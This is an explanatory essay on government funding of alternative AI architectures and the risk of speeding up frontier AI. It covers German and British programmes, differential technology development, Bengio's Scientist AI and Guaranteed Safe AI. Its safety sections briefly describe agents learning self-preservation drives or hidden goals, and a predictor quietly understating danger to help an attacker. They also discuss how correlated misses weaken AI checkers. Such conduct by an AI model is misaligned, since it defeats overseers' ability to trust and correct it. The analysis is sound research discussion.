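# Public funding of new AI architectures and the risk of speeding up frontier AI

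## New architectures, spillover and the order of technologies

Public funding of new AI architectures is government support for research into ways of building AI models that differ from the transformer, the design behind most of today's leading language models. An architecture is the arrangement of a model's parts and the route that information takes through them. Supporters expect the research to make their country more competitive, or to make AI safer by providing more than one kind of system to rely on. Critics worry that companies developing frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, could adopt whatever works and reach dangerous capabilities sooner. The dispute depends partly on what a new architecture changes technically, and partly on an older argument about the order in which technologies arrive.

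### How a transformer works and what it costs

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The transformer dates from *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), and its central operation is attention, which lets each token draw on every other token in the sequence. (Models that generate text usually restrict this to earlier tokens, which roughly halves the work and leaves the pattern of growth unchanged.)

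For every token, the model computes three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. It scores the token against every token by multiplying the first token's query by the other's key, entry by entry, and adding up the results. A function called softmax turns each token's scores into weights that add up to one. The token's new representation is the sum of all the values, each multiplied by its weight. In the sentence "The bridge closed after the flood because it had cracked", a large weight between "it" and "bridge" would add information about the bridge to the model's representation of "it". A large model repeats this in dozens of layers, with other processing in between.

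Attention compares each of a text's n queries with each of its n keys, so it needs n² scores, which is a million for 1,000 tokens and a hundred million for 10,000. *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026) gives the amount of computation for each step. If the queries, keys and values are lists of length d, and the model's internal representation of a token has the same length, computing them takes work proportional to nd². Computing the scores and the weighted sum each takes work proportional to n²d. The total grows as n²d + nd², and the two terms are equal when n equals d. The quadratic term, n²d, therefore adds little to the total for texts much shorter than d tokens but makes up most of it for much longer ones.

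In 2017 this looked like a good trade-off. The main rivals were recurrent networks, which read a sequence one step at a time, and *Attention Is All You Need* compared the two. Self-attention (attention within a single sequence) was faster when the sequence was shorter than the representation dimension d, as sentences in machine translation usually were. It also suited chips that do many calculations at once, because it connected all positions in a constant number of sequential operations, while a recurrent layer needed a number that grew with the sequence's length. The trade-off gets worse when the input is a whole book or a large body of computer code.

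Engineers have made attention more efficient, but its running time still grows with the square of the input length. The algorithm in *Self-attention Does Not Need O(n^2) Memory* (2021) produces exactly the same output as ordinary attention with far less memory. Multi-query attention, which *Poolformer* (2025) describes, is significantly faster because the parallel copies of attention within a layer share one set of keys and values.

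There is a theoretical reason to think this will not change. Keles, Wijewardena and Hegde (2022) proved in *On The Computational Complexity of Self-Attention* that the running time must be quadratic in the length of the input unless the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis is false. That hypothesis is a widely used conjecture that, roughly, no method for solving a standard class of logic problems does much better than trying every combination. The result covers several variants of attention and applies to approximate as well as exact computation. They also found a way to approximate attention in linear time using a polynomial, but its running time rises exponentially with the polynomial's order, so greater precision soon takes far more computation. Anyone who wants to process long inputs with little computation therefore has a reason to look for a design that computes something other than attention.

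### State-space models and neurosymbolic systems

A state-space model is one such design. It reads a sequence step by step and keeps a memory of fixed size, the state. At each step it multiplies the old state by one matrix, adds the new token multiplied by a second matrix, and reads its output off the result through a third:

h(t) = A·h(t−1) + B·x(t), and y(t) = C·h(t)

Here x is the input, h the state and y the output, and training sets the values of A, B and C. In some newer versions the matrices vary with the token, so that the model can retain some inputs and discard others. Every step takes the same amount of computation, so processing ten times as much text takes ten times the computation, whereas attention scores would take a hundred times as much.

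A state-space model lacks exact access to the past. *Poolformer* notes that a token in a transformer can attend to the other tokens, while a recurrent network, an older relative of the state-space model, has only the current token and a compressed summary of what came before. After processing a 300-page contract, a state-space model may retain no precise trace of a clause on page four, whereas a transformer with the whole contract in its input still has a key and a value for every word of that clause. State-space models do have a commercially important advantage over the older recurrent networks, because their linear state update allows training software to process all the steps of a sequence in parallel.

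Neurosymbolic AI departs from current practice in another way, by combining neural networks with explicit rules, logic or search. In one common form, a neural network proposes steps and a symbolic checker accepts or rejects them. In a geometry proof, for example, the network proposes the next line, and the checker, an ordinary program with the rules of inference written into it, tests whether that line follows from the earlier ones. If the line fails the test, the network proposes another, so bad proposals waste time but never enter the finished proof.

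A neurosymbolic system in which a neural network makes proposals and a symbolic checker tests them can guarantee only what its rules cover. The checker can confirm that a step follows from the axioms, but not that somebody stated the right theorem, and nobody has written a complete set of rules for good medical advice. The network may also be a transformer, so a grant for "neurosymbolic AI" can fund either an alternative to the dominant architecture or an addition to it.

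### Shared flaws and capabilities spillover

If nearly all advanced AI systems rest on one architecture, a weakness in it could make them fail in the same way at the same time, with no differently built system to check them against or switch to. Companies have little reason to pay for a second design while the first keeps improving, so advocates of architectural diversity want governments to fund alternatives.

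The main worry about funding new architectures is capabilities spillover, which is progress in frontier AI that results from research funded for another purpose. When that purpose is safety, it is usually called a "capabilities externality". Suppose a ministry pays a university group to develop a state-space model because its failures might differ from a transformer's. The group publishes a new kind of layer that processes long documents with a tenth of the usual computation. A frontier developer inserts that layer between the attention layers of its next model, reaches the same performance with less computation, and uses the savings for a larger training run. The ministry's funding has therefore helped to build a stronger version of the existing kind of system.

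The developer in this example did not have to abandon the transformer. Layers are modular enough that a company can adopt one useful part of a rival design and leave out the rest, including whatever made that design safer.

### Differential technology development

Whether the ministry made a mistake depends on how its grant affected the order of events. The philosopher Nick Bostrom put order at the centre of technology policy in *Existential Risks* (2002). He began by arguing that it is probably impossible to prevent a feasible technology with large commercial potential, because there are many independent powers and limited means of monitoring them. An imperfect ban is good enough for some technologies, but a single breach of a ban on others, such as self-replicating weapons, could be fatal.

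According to Bostrom, people can influence how fast various technologies develop and perhaps the order in which they arrive. He proposed "differential technological development", which means slowing down the "implementation" of dangerous technologies and speeding up that of helpful ones, above all any that reduce the hazards other technologies create. In biotechnology, this meant promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and sensors, and delaying biological weapons for as long as possible. He considered an advance neutral for security if it helped attack and defence equally, unless a responsible country made it first.

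Bostrom also listed superintelligence among the technologies to promote. He reasoned that humanity would have to face its dangers eventually, and that getting it early would help against other risks, particularly nanotechnology. So the original version of the strategy gave no general reason to slow AI down, and people who now use it to argue for slowing AI need a further premise about how dangerous advanced AI is.

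In 2019, Bostrom restated the principle to say that actors should slow the *development* of harmful technologies, particularly any that add to existential risk (threats to humanity's survival or long-term potential). They should also speed up beneficial technologies, especially those that reduce existential risks from nature or from other technologies. Nielsen (2024) quotes this version in *Notes on Differential Technological Development* but doubts that people can reliably sort technologies this way. The change from "implementation" to "development" is small but relevant here because a research grant affects development, often years before anyone implements the result.

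Sandberg argues in *Differential Technology Development* that the order in which technologies arrive matters even if every feasible technology arrives in the end. He sees no strong reason why vaccines had to come after long-range sea voyages, and says that if they had come first, the New World would have escaped massive pandemics.

### Four categories and two requirements

Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, turned the idea into a tool for research funders and regulators. The paper appeared in *Science and Public Policy* in 2024, retitled *Risk-sensitive innovation*. They model their approach on climate policy, where governments advanced low-emission technologies sooner than the market would have. They analyse a whole portfolio of technologies and how these affect one another's risks, and they distinguish four categories. The examples in the table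 come from the chapter by Sandberg, a co-author of the paper.

| Category | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-increasing technology | Harms society insidiously, or could cause a catastrophe | Research that makes potential pandemic pathogens more transmissible |
| Safety technology | Reduces harm by modifying the risk-increasing technology | Carbon capture at fossil-fuel power plants |
| Defensive technology | Reduces the risk without modifying the technology that causes it | Encryption that withstands quantum computers |
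| Substitute technology | Gives similar benefits to a risk-increasing technology with less risk | Clean energy in place of fossil fuels |

A new AI architecture has no fixed place in this table. If it were easier to control than the transformer and developers switched to it, it would be a substitute. A symbolic checker that blocks bad outputs from an existing model looks more like a safety technology. A layer that needs less compute and that developers add to their transformers is not a substitute, and if it speeds up the development of dangerous capabilities, it belongs in the first row. The classification depends on how developers use the architecture as well as on its design, and the funder has to decide before they use it.

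Sandbrink and colleagues therefore say the strategy requires its users to be able to foresee, or at least identify, a technology's effects and to change its timing. They conclude that both are sometimes possible.

Sandberg describes a failure of foresight from the 1960s, when the Soviet researcher Pyotr Ufimtsev worked on surfaces that do not reflect radar. Officials told him the work had no significant military value, and military censors let him publish it. American engineers translated his book and used it in the stealth bomber project. Sandberg thinks prediction is easier when the risk follows from a defining feature of the technology, when progress comes in small steps, or when the technology spreads slowly. He expects the strategy to work less well for general-purpose technologies, because their effects are unpredictable and mixed. This concern applies to architecture research, since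 the same kind of layer can process text, computer code or DNA sequences.

Past cases are more encouraging for funders who want to speed up a technology. Sandberg estimates that the Manhattan and Apollo projects brought their goals forward by a decade or more, though each took a noticeable share of a superpower's budget. Solar power is the more useful precedent. It received long support while it was uncompetitive, and the price of modules has fallen by about 20% with every doubling of the total volume shipped. Slowing a field by withholding money is harder, because a project needs only one willing funder, so stopping it requires every capable funder to abstain. When the United States barred federal funding from 1996 for research that creates, destroys or harms human embryos, private funders carried on and some states put in their own money.

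Governments also have levers other than grants. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) applies the same strategy to the allocation of computing power, for instance through subsidised access for defensive uses such as protection against cyberattacks. For research money, the disagreement comes down to four positions:

- Fund new architectures to gain capability, which is the aim of public programmes that seek a national route to leading AI.
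- Fund them as a safety measure, so that advanced systems do not all share the transformer's flaws.
- Withhold the money, because frontier developers could adopt the results and reach dangerous capabilities sooner.
- Fund them under conditions that favour the safety benefits and limit what spills over.

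## The governments' case: a route to leading AI

The German and British governments fund new AI architectures so that their countries can compete in frontier AI. The programmes are meant to produce more capable AI, so their designers have little reason to object to faster progress in itself. The problem for them is that foreign competitors could use the results too.

### Germany's Next Frontier AI Challenge

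SPRIND, Germany's Federal Agency for Breakthrough Innovation, launched Next Frontier AI in December 2025 as a five-to-seven-year effort to build at least three frontier AI companies in Europe. In *Leapfrogging Our Way to European Sovereignty in AI* (2025), the agency proposed "leapfrogging to the next frontier" and ruled out joining the current race over large language models.

The effort began with a €125 million competition, the agency's largest so far according to SPRIND's *The Vision* (2026). Ten teams start, and a jury can cut the field to six and then to three. The figures and milestones below come from SPRIND's briefing for applicants, *Next Frontier AI Challenge* (2026).

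| Stage | Teams | Length | Funding per team | Some of the milestones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 7 months | €3 million | First evidence for the idea, such as a technical report or preprint; signs that the method improves with scale or shows new behaviour |
| 2 | 6 | 8 months | €8 million | Those signs confirmed or refuted; first "technical secrets" that improve relevant measures five- to tenfold |
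| 3 | 3 | 9 months | €15.5 million | A working prototype; users testing applications; several technical secrets in use |

If every place is filled, the three stages will cost €124.5 million, with about a quarter of that spent in the first. SPRIND takes no shares in the companies. It will also help the three winners raise up to €1 billion each from public and private investors, nearly 40 times the €26.5 million each will have received from the competition.

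SPRIND wants teams to aim for the next "S-curve". The term describes how a technology often improves slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as it nears its limits, when a different technology may start its own curve. The agency therefore excludes incremental improvements to the transformer, copies of established models, small efficiency gains such as storing a model's numbers with less precision, and projects whose main idea is to make existing systems bigger. According to SPRIND's *Ten Teams Selected for Next Frontier AI* (2026), each team had to propose at least a tenfold improvement on an important measure, such as energy use, the amount of data needed for training, or the ability to keep learning.

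The agency announced its ten teams in July 2026, after receiving applications from more than 30 countries. Three teams are German, two are British, two are French, two are Swiss and one is Italian. Some work on robots and on "world models", which predict how an environment will change. Other projects concern systems that keep learning from every interaction, the automation of scientific discovery, AI that reads live measurements from machines, and algorithms that invent industrial hardware.

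One project fits poorly with the plan to leave the language-model race. SPRIND says it aims to make large language models more efficient by training a model on the weights of other neural networks (the numbers that a network learns in training) instead of on text or images. The idea may well be radical, but if it works, companies that already run large language models would benefit first, and they could use it without changing architecture.

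The challenge has no results yet. In late November 2026 its main page, SPRIND's *Next Frontier AI*, still showed the competition in its first stage, and the jury is due to make its first cut in February 2027. SPRIND has also moved into hardware. IO+'s *Dutch and German agencies pool €40M to speed up AI chip design* (2026) describes a joint programme with NADI, a new Dutch agency, for teams that use AI to design chips for training and running AI models. The agencies hope to shorten design times from years to weeks.

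### Britain's BOLD and SOFAIR labs

The British programme funds university researchers. In March 2026 the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), a public research funder, invited bids for a single lab with up to £40 million over six years. It asked for work "not currently pursued by commercial AI labs" because it is at an early stage or has a high risk of failure. In June, UKRI, the national funding body that includes EPSRC, announced two labs instead, with up to £60 million between them.

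University College London leads SOFAIR, the Science of Fundamental AI Research Lab, which will explore new architectures, including some that can run on widely available hardware. The University of Oxford leads BOLD, the British Open-ended Learning and Discovery Lab, which focuses on new learning algorithms, AI that works alongside people, and robots. SOFAIR is closer to architecture funding in the strict sense, because a new learning algorithm might come with a new architecture or might work just as well on a transformer.

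According to UKRI, SOFAIR will build open-source models and BOLD will turn its breakthroughs into open-source tools. Both labs will also get support for creating spin-out companies. David Barber, who leads SOFAIR, observed that today's systems often share similar architectures. The safety case for funding alternatives starts from the same observation, but Barber concluded from it that new open-source models would make Britain less dependent on a few suppliers.

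Each lab gets about £8 million at first, including £2 million for at least ten doctoral students. The remaining £44 million or so of the £60 million depends on an assessment that UKRI scheduled for autumn 2026. No outcome appears to be public yet. The original invitation, EPSRC's *Fundamental AI Research Lab (Grant)*, gave the start of February 2027 as the target for confirming the result, so both governments may decide which projects to continue at about the same time.

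EPSRC also promised computing time. When it still planned one lab, it guaranteed 2 million hours a year on GPUs, the chips used to train most AI models. That equals about 230 GPUs running day and night, which is plenty for testing ideas on small models but far less than a frontier company uses.

### The United States and China

The United States already has most of the leading AI developers, and its government wants the next paradigm to be American too. In *America's AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025, the White House suggested that future breakthroughs could change what is possible with AI as much as large language models did. It recommended prioritizing theoretical, computational and experimental research that would keep the country ahead in discovering new paradigms that advance AI's capabilities. Spillover therefore means something different for the United States than for Germany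 or Britain, because the US policy succeeds if an American frontier company adopts a design that American taxpayers funded.

Hannas, Chang and colleagues (2025) gave a more defensive reason in *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). They write that some Chinese scientists doubt that language models alone will lead to general AI, and that the Chinese state supports a range of other approaches. Western companies have concentrated on language models. If those models don't lead to general AI, the United States could have to catch up in fields where China has years of practice, so the report recommends that the US government support alternatives as well.

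This is an argument for insurance, so it can be sound even if language models probably won't stall. It is harder to say how much governments should spend on that insurance. Language models have kept improving since January 2025, which weakens the case for preparing for their failure. China is also still working on them. SPRIND names the Chinese company DeepSeek alongside OpenAI and Anthropic as investing billions in foundation models, the large general models on which developers build other products. And the fact that a government is trying many alternatives isn't evidence that any of them will work.

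### Why a smaller spender might aim for the next paradigm

Germany and Britain argue that they need a different way to compete with the leading AI companies. Jakob Foerster, who leads Britain's BOLD, says the UK can't win simply by outspending the largest technology companies on data and computing power, so BOLD will look for new ways to build AI. Jano Costard, who runs challenges at Germany's SPRIND, says a country that copies what the leading labs did five years ago ends up "five years behind".

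The argument is that huge data centres give a company the greatest advantage while progress comes from making existing methods bigger. If a new method needed far less data or computation, a smaller lab could do work that is now out of its reach. The leading companies have little reason to look for such a method. A first test of an idea is also cheap compared with building those data centres. SPRIND is spending €3 million per team on seven months of work. Even if most of the ten ideas failed, the programme might still be worth its cost if one of them produced a major company.

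The funders also care about control. SPRIND argued on an early version of the initiative's website, *What if the next frontier lab was yours to build?*, that frontier AI "encodes values and power" and that Europe gives both away when it relies on models built elsewhere. Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister, made a similar claim in *Government to create new lab to keep UK in the fast lane*, a release from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). He said Britain could build its values into the technology from the outset if the breakthroughs happened there.

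Some prominent Europeans doubt that a small budget can produce leading AI. In November 2026, 59 entrepreneurs and scientists, including the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Sepp Hochreiter, asked the European Union for a large dedicated AI budget. IO+'s *LeCun, ElevenLabs, DeepL urge EU to put AI in the next budget* (2026) quotes their warning against trying to win "a heavyweight fight with featherweight budgets". In their letter, they compared European funding with the hundreds of billions of dollars that American companies are spending on AI infrastructure this year. SPRIND's €125 million, spread over two years, is less than a thousandth of that.

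SPRIND would largely agree. In an interview reported by the Croatian news site tportal in *Njemačka kreće u lov na Ameriku i Kinu milijunskim projektom*, Costard called the €125 million only a first step, meant to open the way to several billion euros of further investment. So the cheap route covers only the discovery of a method. Turning that method into a frontier system would still take a great deal of money, and by then others may have the method too.

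### Who gains when the results are open

An improvement that everyone can use doesn't help a small lab catch up. Effective compute is the amount of physical computation multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, which rises as a system needs less computation to reach a given level of performance. Suppose a frontier company has a thousand times as much computing power as a public lab, and the lab finds a method that gets the same result with a tenth of the computation. While only the lab has the method, the company's lead in effective compute shrinks from a thousandfold to a hundredfold. Once the lab publishes the method and the company adopts it, the lead returns to a thousandfold, and both have ten times as much effective compute as before.

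SPRIND asked its teams to promise at least a tenfold improvement. In this example, that doesn't close the gap even under perfect secrecy. A challenger needs a much larger gain, or an ability that the older methods can't provide however much is spent on them, and Costard talks about new abilities of that kind. The example also assumes that both sides benefit equally. A method that works well on small machines but stops improving on large ones would favour the smaller lab.

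SPRIND's milestones are evidence against that last possibility. By the end of the final stage, teams should have recognisable scaling laws, which predict how much performance improves as a developer adds data or computation. This requirement makes sense because the winners will ask investors for a billion euros. But a team that meets it will have shown that its method works best for whoever can spend the most on it, and at first that will be an existing frontier company.

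Open publication serves some aims very well. In June 2026, the British government said in DSIT's *UK backs new AI labs to make technology cheaper* that it wanted AI that businesses and public services could run at lower cost, perhaps on ordinary consumer computers. A hospital that can run a good enough model on its own machines benefits even if a company in California has a better one. The objection applies to the programme's other aim, making Britain a leader in AI.

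The British programme also brings large companies close to the research. EPSRC lists investment from frontier labs among its goals and expects staff exchanges with industrial partners. The government chose Raia Hadsell, a vice-president of research at Google DeepMind, to chair the panel that assessed the bids. The chip companies NVIDIA and AMD are collaborators in BOLD, which the University of Oxford says aims to accelerate progress in AI. None of this is improper, and academics who want to test ideas at scale need partners with hardware. But frontier developers are likely to hear early about anything that works.

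Supporters can reply that the people who developed a method know which experiments failed and which details matter, and that a competitor with only the paper has to rediscover much of this. If those people stay, the country keeps an advantage for a while, even when the code is public. Doctoral training produces more such people, and spin-outs give them a reason to stay. SPRIND can already point to founders who built AI at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Hugging Face and then chose to work in Europe.

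SPRIND's programme fits this reply better than the British one. Its teams keep ownership of what they produce, gather proprietary datasets and are supposed to find technical secrets. They must have their effective headquarters in the European Union, a European Free Trade Association country (such as Switzerland or Norway), Israel or the United Kingdom. The British labs have promised openness, so they depend much more on skilled people staying in the country.

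The weak point in both programmes is how long the head start would last. Google researchers wrote the paper that introduced the transformer, but other companies built much of the industry that followed. tportal reports that European institutions worry that European inventions too often end up in American companies or never grow into global ones. A founder who left OpenAI for Zurich can go back, or sell the company. A few months would hardly be enough time to raise €1 billion and build a frontier system. Several years might be, but the funders have not shown that their lead would last that long.

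### What the funders require on risk

EPSRC's call includes a clause on responsible innovation. In it, EPSRC accepts a duty of care to encourage reflection on the ethical and social effects of the research it sponsors, and requires the lab to build the principles of responsible innovation into all its activities. Bias, privacy, security and ethics are to be considered "where appropriate".

Ethics was one of four criteria in the lowest tier of EPSRC's scoring, and applicants had up to 500 words to discuss it. EPSRC required them to consider the wider implications of their work and explain how they would minimise unintended harm, such as research misuse. The call had no clause on the risk of bringing about dangerous frontier capabilities sooner. Applicants could have discussed what a frontier developer might do with a more efficient architecture, but the call did not require it.

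The security clauses mostly concern who gets access. The lab must check its international partners and deal with regulators if concerns arise under the National Security and Investment Act, which lets ministers review and block some company takeovers. The clauses could matter if a foreign buyer wanted one of the spin-outs, but they would not affect a method that anyone can download. Elsewhere in the call, EPSRC asks for data, code and implementation to be as open as possible and for the lab to help industry take up its results.

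The two labs' final grants may be stricter than the call, because EPSRC said it would confirm additional conditions when it made the award. The government also keeps some influence through the assessment, which most of the money depends on, and through an independent advisory board that meets every quarter. EPSRC said the board should include industry, academia and DSIT, but did not ask for a member with expertise in AI safety.

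SPRIND's briefing has less on the subject. The jury judges teams on their approach, plan, people and economic prospects, and the briefing's descriptions of these four criteria don't mention safety or misuse. If a team doesn't use its results commercially, SPRIND can require it to license them to others on fair terms, for up to three years after the agreement ends. This is presumably meant to stop useful work from being wasted. The briefing doesn't limit who the licensees can be, though it refers applicants to a separate participation agreement for the full terms.

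In SPRIND's *Next Frontier AI* (2026), a collection of interviews with the jury, the AI researcher and jury member Andreas Köpf says that AI systems are on the brink of accelerating their own development and could eventually do so recursively. He can raise this when the jury meets in February, but the four criteria in the briefing don't require him to.

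## The safety case for funding alternatives

People who want public money for new architectures on safety grounds make two arguments. The first is that if developers build every advanced system the same way, the systems may all fail the same way. The second is that a different design might be safer in itself and could replace today's systems. These arguments favour different grants, because a state-space model would add variety even if it were no safer than a transformer, while a safer training method would be valuable even if every developer applied it to transformers.

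Critics object to both because better reasoning and greater reliability are capabilities, so frontier developers will want them too. Yoshua Bengio, the Turing Award-winning computer scientist behind one of the main proposals for a safer design, accepts the premise. "Safety is itself a core capability", he said in his laboratory's announcement of new funding from Canada and Germany (LawZero, 2026). Bengio sees this as a reason to fund safety research, while someone who fears faster progress would ask who else will use the results.

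### Variety as insurance

Suppose one AI system checks another's work, and each misses one dangerous action in 100. If their misses are independent, both miss the same action about once in 10,000. If they miss exactly the same actions, both miss one in 100, and the second system adds nothing. Partial overlap is nearly as bad, because if half of each system's misses come from a shared flaw, both will miss about one dangerous action in 200. A new architecture that removed half of a complete overlap would therefore only halve the risk.

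Variety can help even when no system fails badly. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) models employers who rank job applicants with either a shared algorithm or their own evaluators. If two employers use the same ranking, the second to hire gets the algorithm's second choice, whereas separate rankings would often give that employer its own first choice. Sharing the algorithm can therefore lower the average quality of hires, even when it is more accurate than either employer's evaluators and each employer does best by using it.

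This gives the market argument some support. A company that adopts a less popular design bears the full loss if its product is worse, while everyone shares the benefit of systems that fail differently. But the size of the harm is uncertain. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) bounds the welfare such a hiring market can lose through advice and selfish choices, and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk there. Neither model covers AI systems with access to power stations or computer networks, where one shared failure could do far more damage than a poor hire.

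Sharing an architecture is also different from sharing an algorithm, since two companies' transformers can make different mistakes and models with different architectures can make the same ones. In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani and colleagues (2022) tested whether decision-makers who share components reject or fail the same people. Sharing training data reliably had this effect, but the results for sharing a foundation model were mixed and depended on how developers adapted it. A state-space model trained on the same web pages as a transformer might therefore make many of the same errors. A funder who wants variety has reason to ask for different data and training methods as well, and to count how often the new system fails on the same cases as the old one.

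The evidence that research has become less varied is suggestive but dated. Klinger and colleagues (2020), in *A narrowing of AI research?*, measured the range of topics in a large collection of AI preprints. The range grew as deep learning spread, then stopped growing and perhaps began to shrink. Companies worked on a narrower set of topics than universities and public bodies, and elite American universities that collaborated with companies were comparatively narrow too. Smaller academic institutions may have been preserving some of the variety, which is a reason to fund them. However, the study measured topics, not architectures, and it came out before the boom in large language models.

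The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence has since taken up the concern. It asked 24 experienced researchers to assess where the field was heading, and one of the 17 chapters in the resulting report, AAAI (2025), covers the diversity of research approaches.

Funding a second architecture for the sake of variety could also help the leading AI companies. A backup is useful only if people can switch to it, so it would have to be nearly as capable as the first architecture, and by then it would interest those companies too. If they merged its best layers into their transformers, as in the hybrid designs that critics worry about, they would gain capability and society would lose much of the variety it had paid for. Supporters can answer that a checker doesn't need to match the system it checks, as long as it is good at spotting dangerous errors and makes different errors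 of its own. That is true of narrow checkers, but a general-purpose replacement would still need similar ability.

### How Scientist AI would work

Bengio's proposal for Scientist AI falls under the substitution argument. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) traces much of the danger from advanced AI to agents, which plan and act in pursuit of goals. Training that rewards an agent for outcomes can teach it the wrong goal, and training on human writing may teach it human drives such as self-preservation. Scientist AI would explain and predict the world without having goals of its own. Bengio and his colleagues want it to help scientists, act as a guardrail on agents, and eventually help people design superintelligent AI more safely.

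A second paper, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), sets out the design in three stages.

The first stage rewrites the training data. If a web page claims that a drug is safe, the rewritten data records who made the claim and when, and the system estimates separately whether the drug is safe. Only direct measurements, completed computations and proofs are recorded as facts. This is meant to stop the system from treating popular claims as true or learning to imitate the people who make them.

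In the second stage, a neural network learns to produce Q(y | x), an estimate of the probability that a statement y is true given a context x. The target is the Bayesian posterior, the probability that a perfectly consistent reasoner would reach after combining its starting assumptions with all the data. For harder questions, a component called the Explainer proposes intermediate statements, such as the steps of a proof. The network then estimates the probability of each statement and combines the results.

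The training must also be "consequence-invariant", meaning that it doesn't reward the predictor for what happens after people act on its answers. If the predictor forecasts a bank run and the forecast causes a panic that makes it come true, ordinary training on outcomes could reinforce a tendency to make self-fulfilling forecasts. In Bengio's design, the bank run can enter the data only as one more event in a later training run.

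The third stage adds a guardrail to check the predictor's outputs. Before releasing an answer or approving an action, the system compares the probability of harm with what it would be if the system abstained. It measures both in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1−p), and blocks the output if the difference exceeds a threshold. For example, if the chance of harm is 1 in 10,000 without the action and 1 in 1,000 with it, the difference is about 2.3, so a threshold of 2 would block the action and a threshold of 3 would allow it.

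The safety argument starts from the idea that a serious plot requires many coordinated lies. A predictor that wanted to help an attacker would have to underestimate the danger again and again, in ways that fit together. Bengio and colleagues argue that very few possible predictors would do this, and that their training gives no signal that favours those few. They prove a bound of this form:

Probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

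R is the largest share of predictors that are dangerous at any level of training error, before accounting for how training favours some predictors over others. C is the most that training can multiply this share by. If R were 1 in a million and C were 100, the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor would be at most 1 in 10,000.

The case for the design depends on C and R being small, which so far has only theoretical support. The 2026 paper gives requirements for rewriting the data but no finished algorithm for doing it. Its guarantee covers hidden goals inside a single predictor, but not deliberate misuse, agents built on top of the predictor, or errors caused by too little data.

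Scientist AI is also distinguished more by its data, training and guardrail than by its architecture, and its neural network could be a transformer. Bengio and colleagues would first adapt existing language models as guardrails and later train a full Scientist AI from scratch, so early versions might add little variety. A full version that learned from rewritten data could add more variety than a new kind of layer trained on the usual web pages.

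### LawZero's money and the spillover objection

LawZero, the non-profit developing Scientist AI, began with philanthropic money. Hemmadi (2025), in *Gates Foundation backs Bengio’s LawZero for AI safety research*, reported that LawZero had US$30 million at its launch in June 2025 and more than US$35 million two months later. Its backers include the Gates Foundation, Schmidt Sciences, Coefficient Giving and the chip company NVIDIA.

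In September 2026, Canada and Germany announced up to C$300 million, about one and a half times the cost of SPRIND's competition. TVN24's *Wspólny projekt Kanady i Niemiec. Pomaga jeden z ojców chrzestnych AI* put Canada's share at C$150 million and Germany's at €100 million. LawZero plans to hire more researchers, open an office in Berlin and build its own computing facility in Canada.

Both governments treat this as more than safety spending. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said the investment would strengthen the country's sovereign AI capacity, and his German counterpart, Karsten Wildberger, also spoke of technological sovereignty. In February 2026, when the two countries launched an alliance to reduce their dependence on foreign technology, they had already named LawZero as a possible area of cooperation, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration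 and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026). So the funders want Scientist AI to be capable as well as safe.

A capable predictor would be useful to anyone building an agent, because an agent that plans has to judge what its actions will lead to. A developer could list a thousand possible actions, ask Scientist AI for the probability that each would achieve a goal, carry out the best one, and include the result in the next question. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that feeding the system's outputs and new observations back into it would turn it into an agent, and that hostile actors might do this on purpose.

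They mainly reply that the same training makes the predictor both safe and accurate. In their view, more computing power brings the predictor closer to the single best answer, so it becomes safer as it becomes more capable. If this is right, it answers the worry that a stronger Scientist AI would develop dangerous goals, but other developers could still remove the guardrail and use the accurate predictor to build agents.

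The guardrail is a better reply. Companies are already building powerful agents, and a trustworthy check on their actions could reduce the danger even if Scientist AI never replaces any of them. But the companies would have to install the check and let it block actions, even when that costs them money. It also matters who gets the underlying model, and LawZero didn't say in its funding announcement whether it would publish the model.

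### Guaranteed Safe AI and checkable reasoning

Guaranteed Safe AI relies on proof. A company building a bridge might test it with heavy lorries, but it would also calculate how much weight the bridge can hold. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple and colleagues (2024) argue that developers of sufficiently risky AI should bear the burden of proof and provide something like that calculation.

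The proposal has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, for example by limiting how much an action may raise the probability of an accident. A verifier then checks a proof that the AI meets the specification within the world model, and the AI cannot act if the proof fails.

Neurosymbolic researchers generally like this approach because nobody has to trust the neural network that found the answer. The network can search in ways no human understands, as long as a small, well-studied program can check what it finds. A proof that a program sorts lists correctly covers every possible list, while tests might cover a thousand.

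The same division of labour can work for machines. Engineers can sometimes prove that a machine will return to a safe state by finding a Lyapunov function, a number that is zero at the safe state, positive everywhere else, and always falling as the machine runs, much like the energy of a pendulum slowed by friction. Finding such a function for a complicated machine can be very hard, but checking one is much easier, so the AI can search for it and the checker can verify the result.

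As with any symbolic checker, the guarantee covers only what people have written down. If the world model leaves out a way for a pump to fail, a valid proof can still certify a pump that is unsafe. The approach suits software best because engineers can describe the whole system fairly precisely.

### What happened to ARIA's programme

The British government has been funding this approach since 2024 through the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which backs ambitious, high-risk research. David Dalrymple led ARIA's £59 million Safeguarded AI programme until Nora Ammann took over, and he now advises it. The original plan was to build a "gatekeeper" that would let powerful AI act only with a safety guarantee. ARIA hoped a successful demonstration would help persuade governments and companies to make gatekeepers standard for deploying powerful AI.

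ARIA had planned to give £18 million to a non-profit to develop machine-learning capabilities for the gatekeeper. It cancelled this part of the plan in 2025 because frontier models were improving faster than Dalrymple had expected. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), he said he now expected many of the necessary capabilities to arrive soon "by default". ARIA moved the money to its tools for mathematical modelling and proof.

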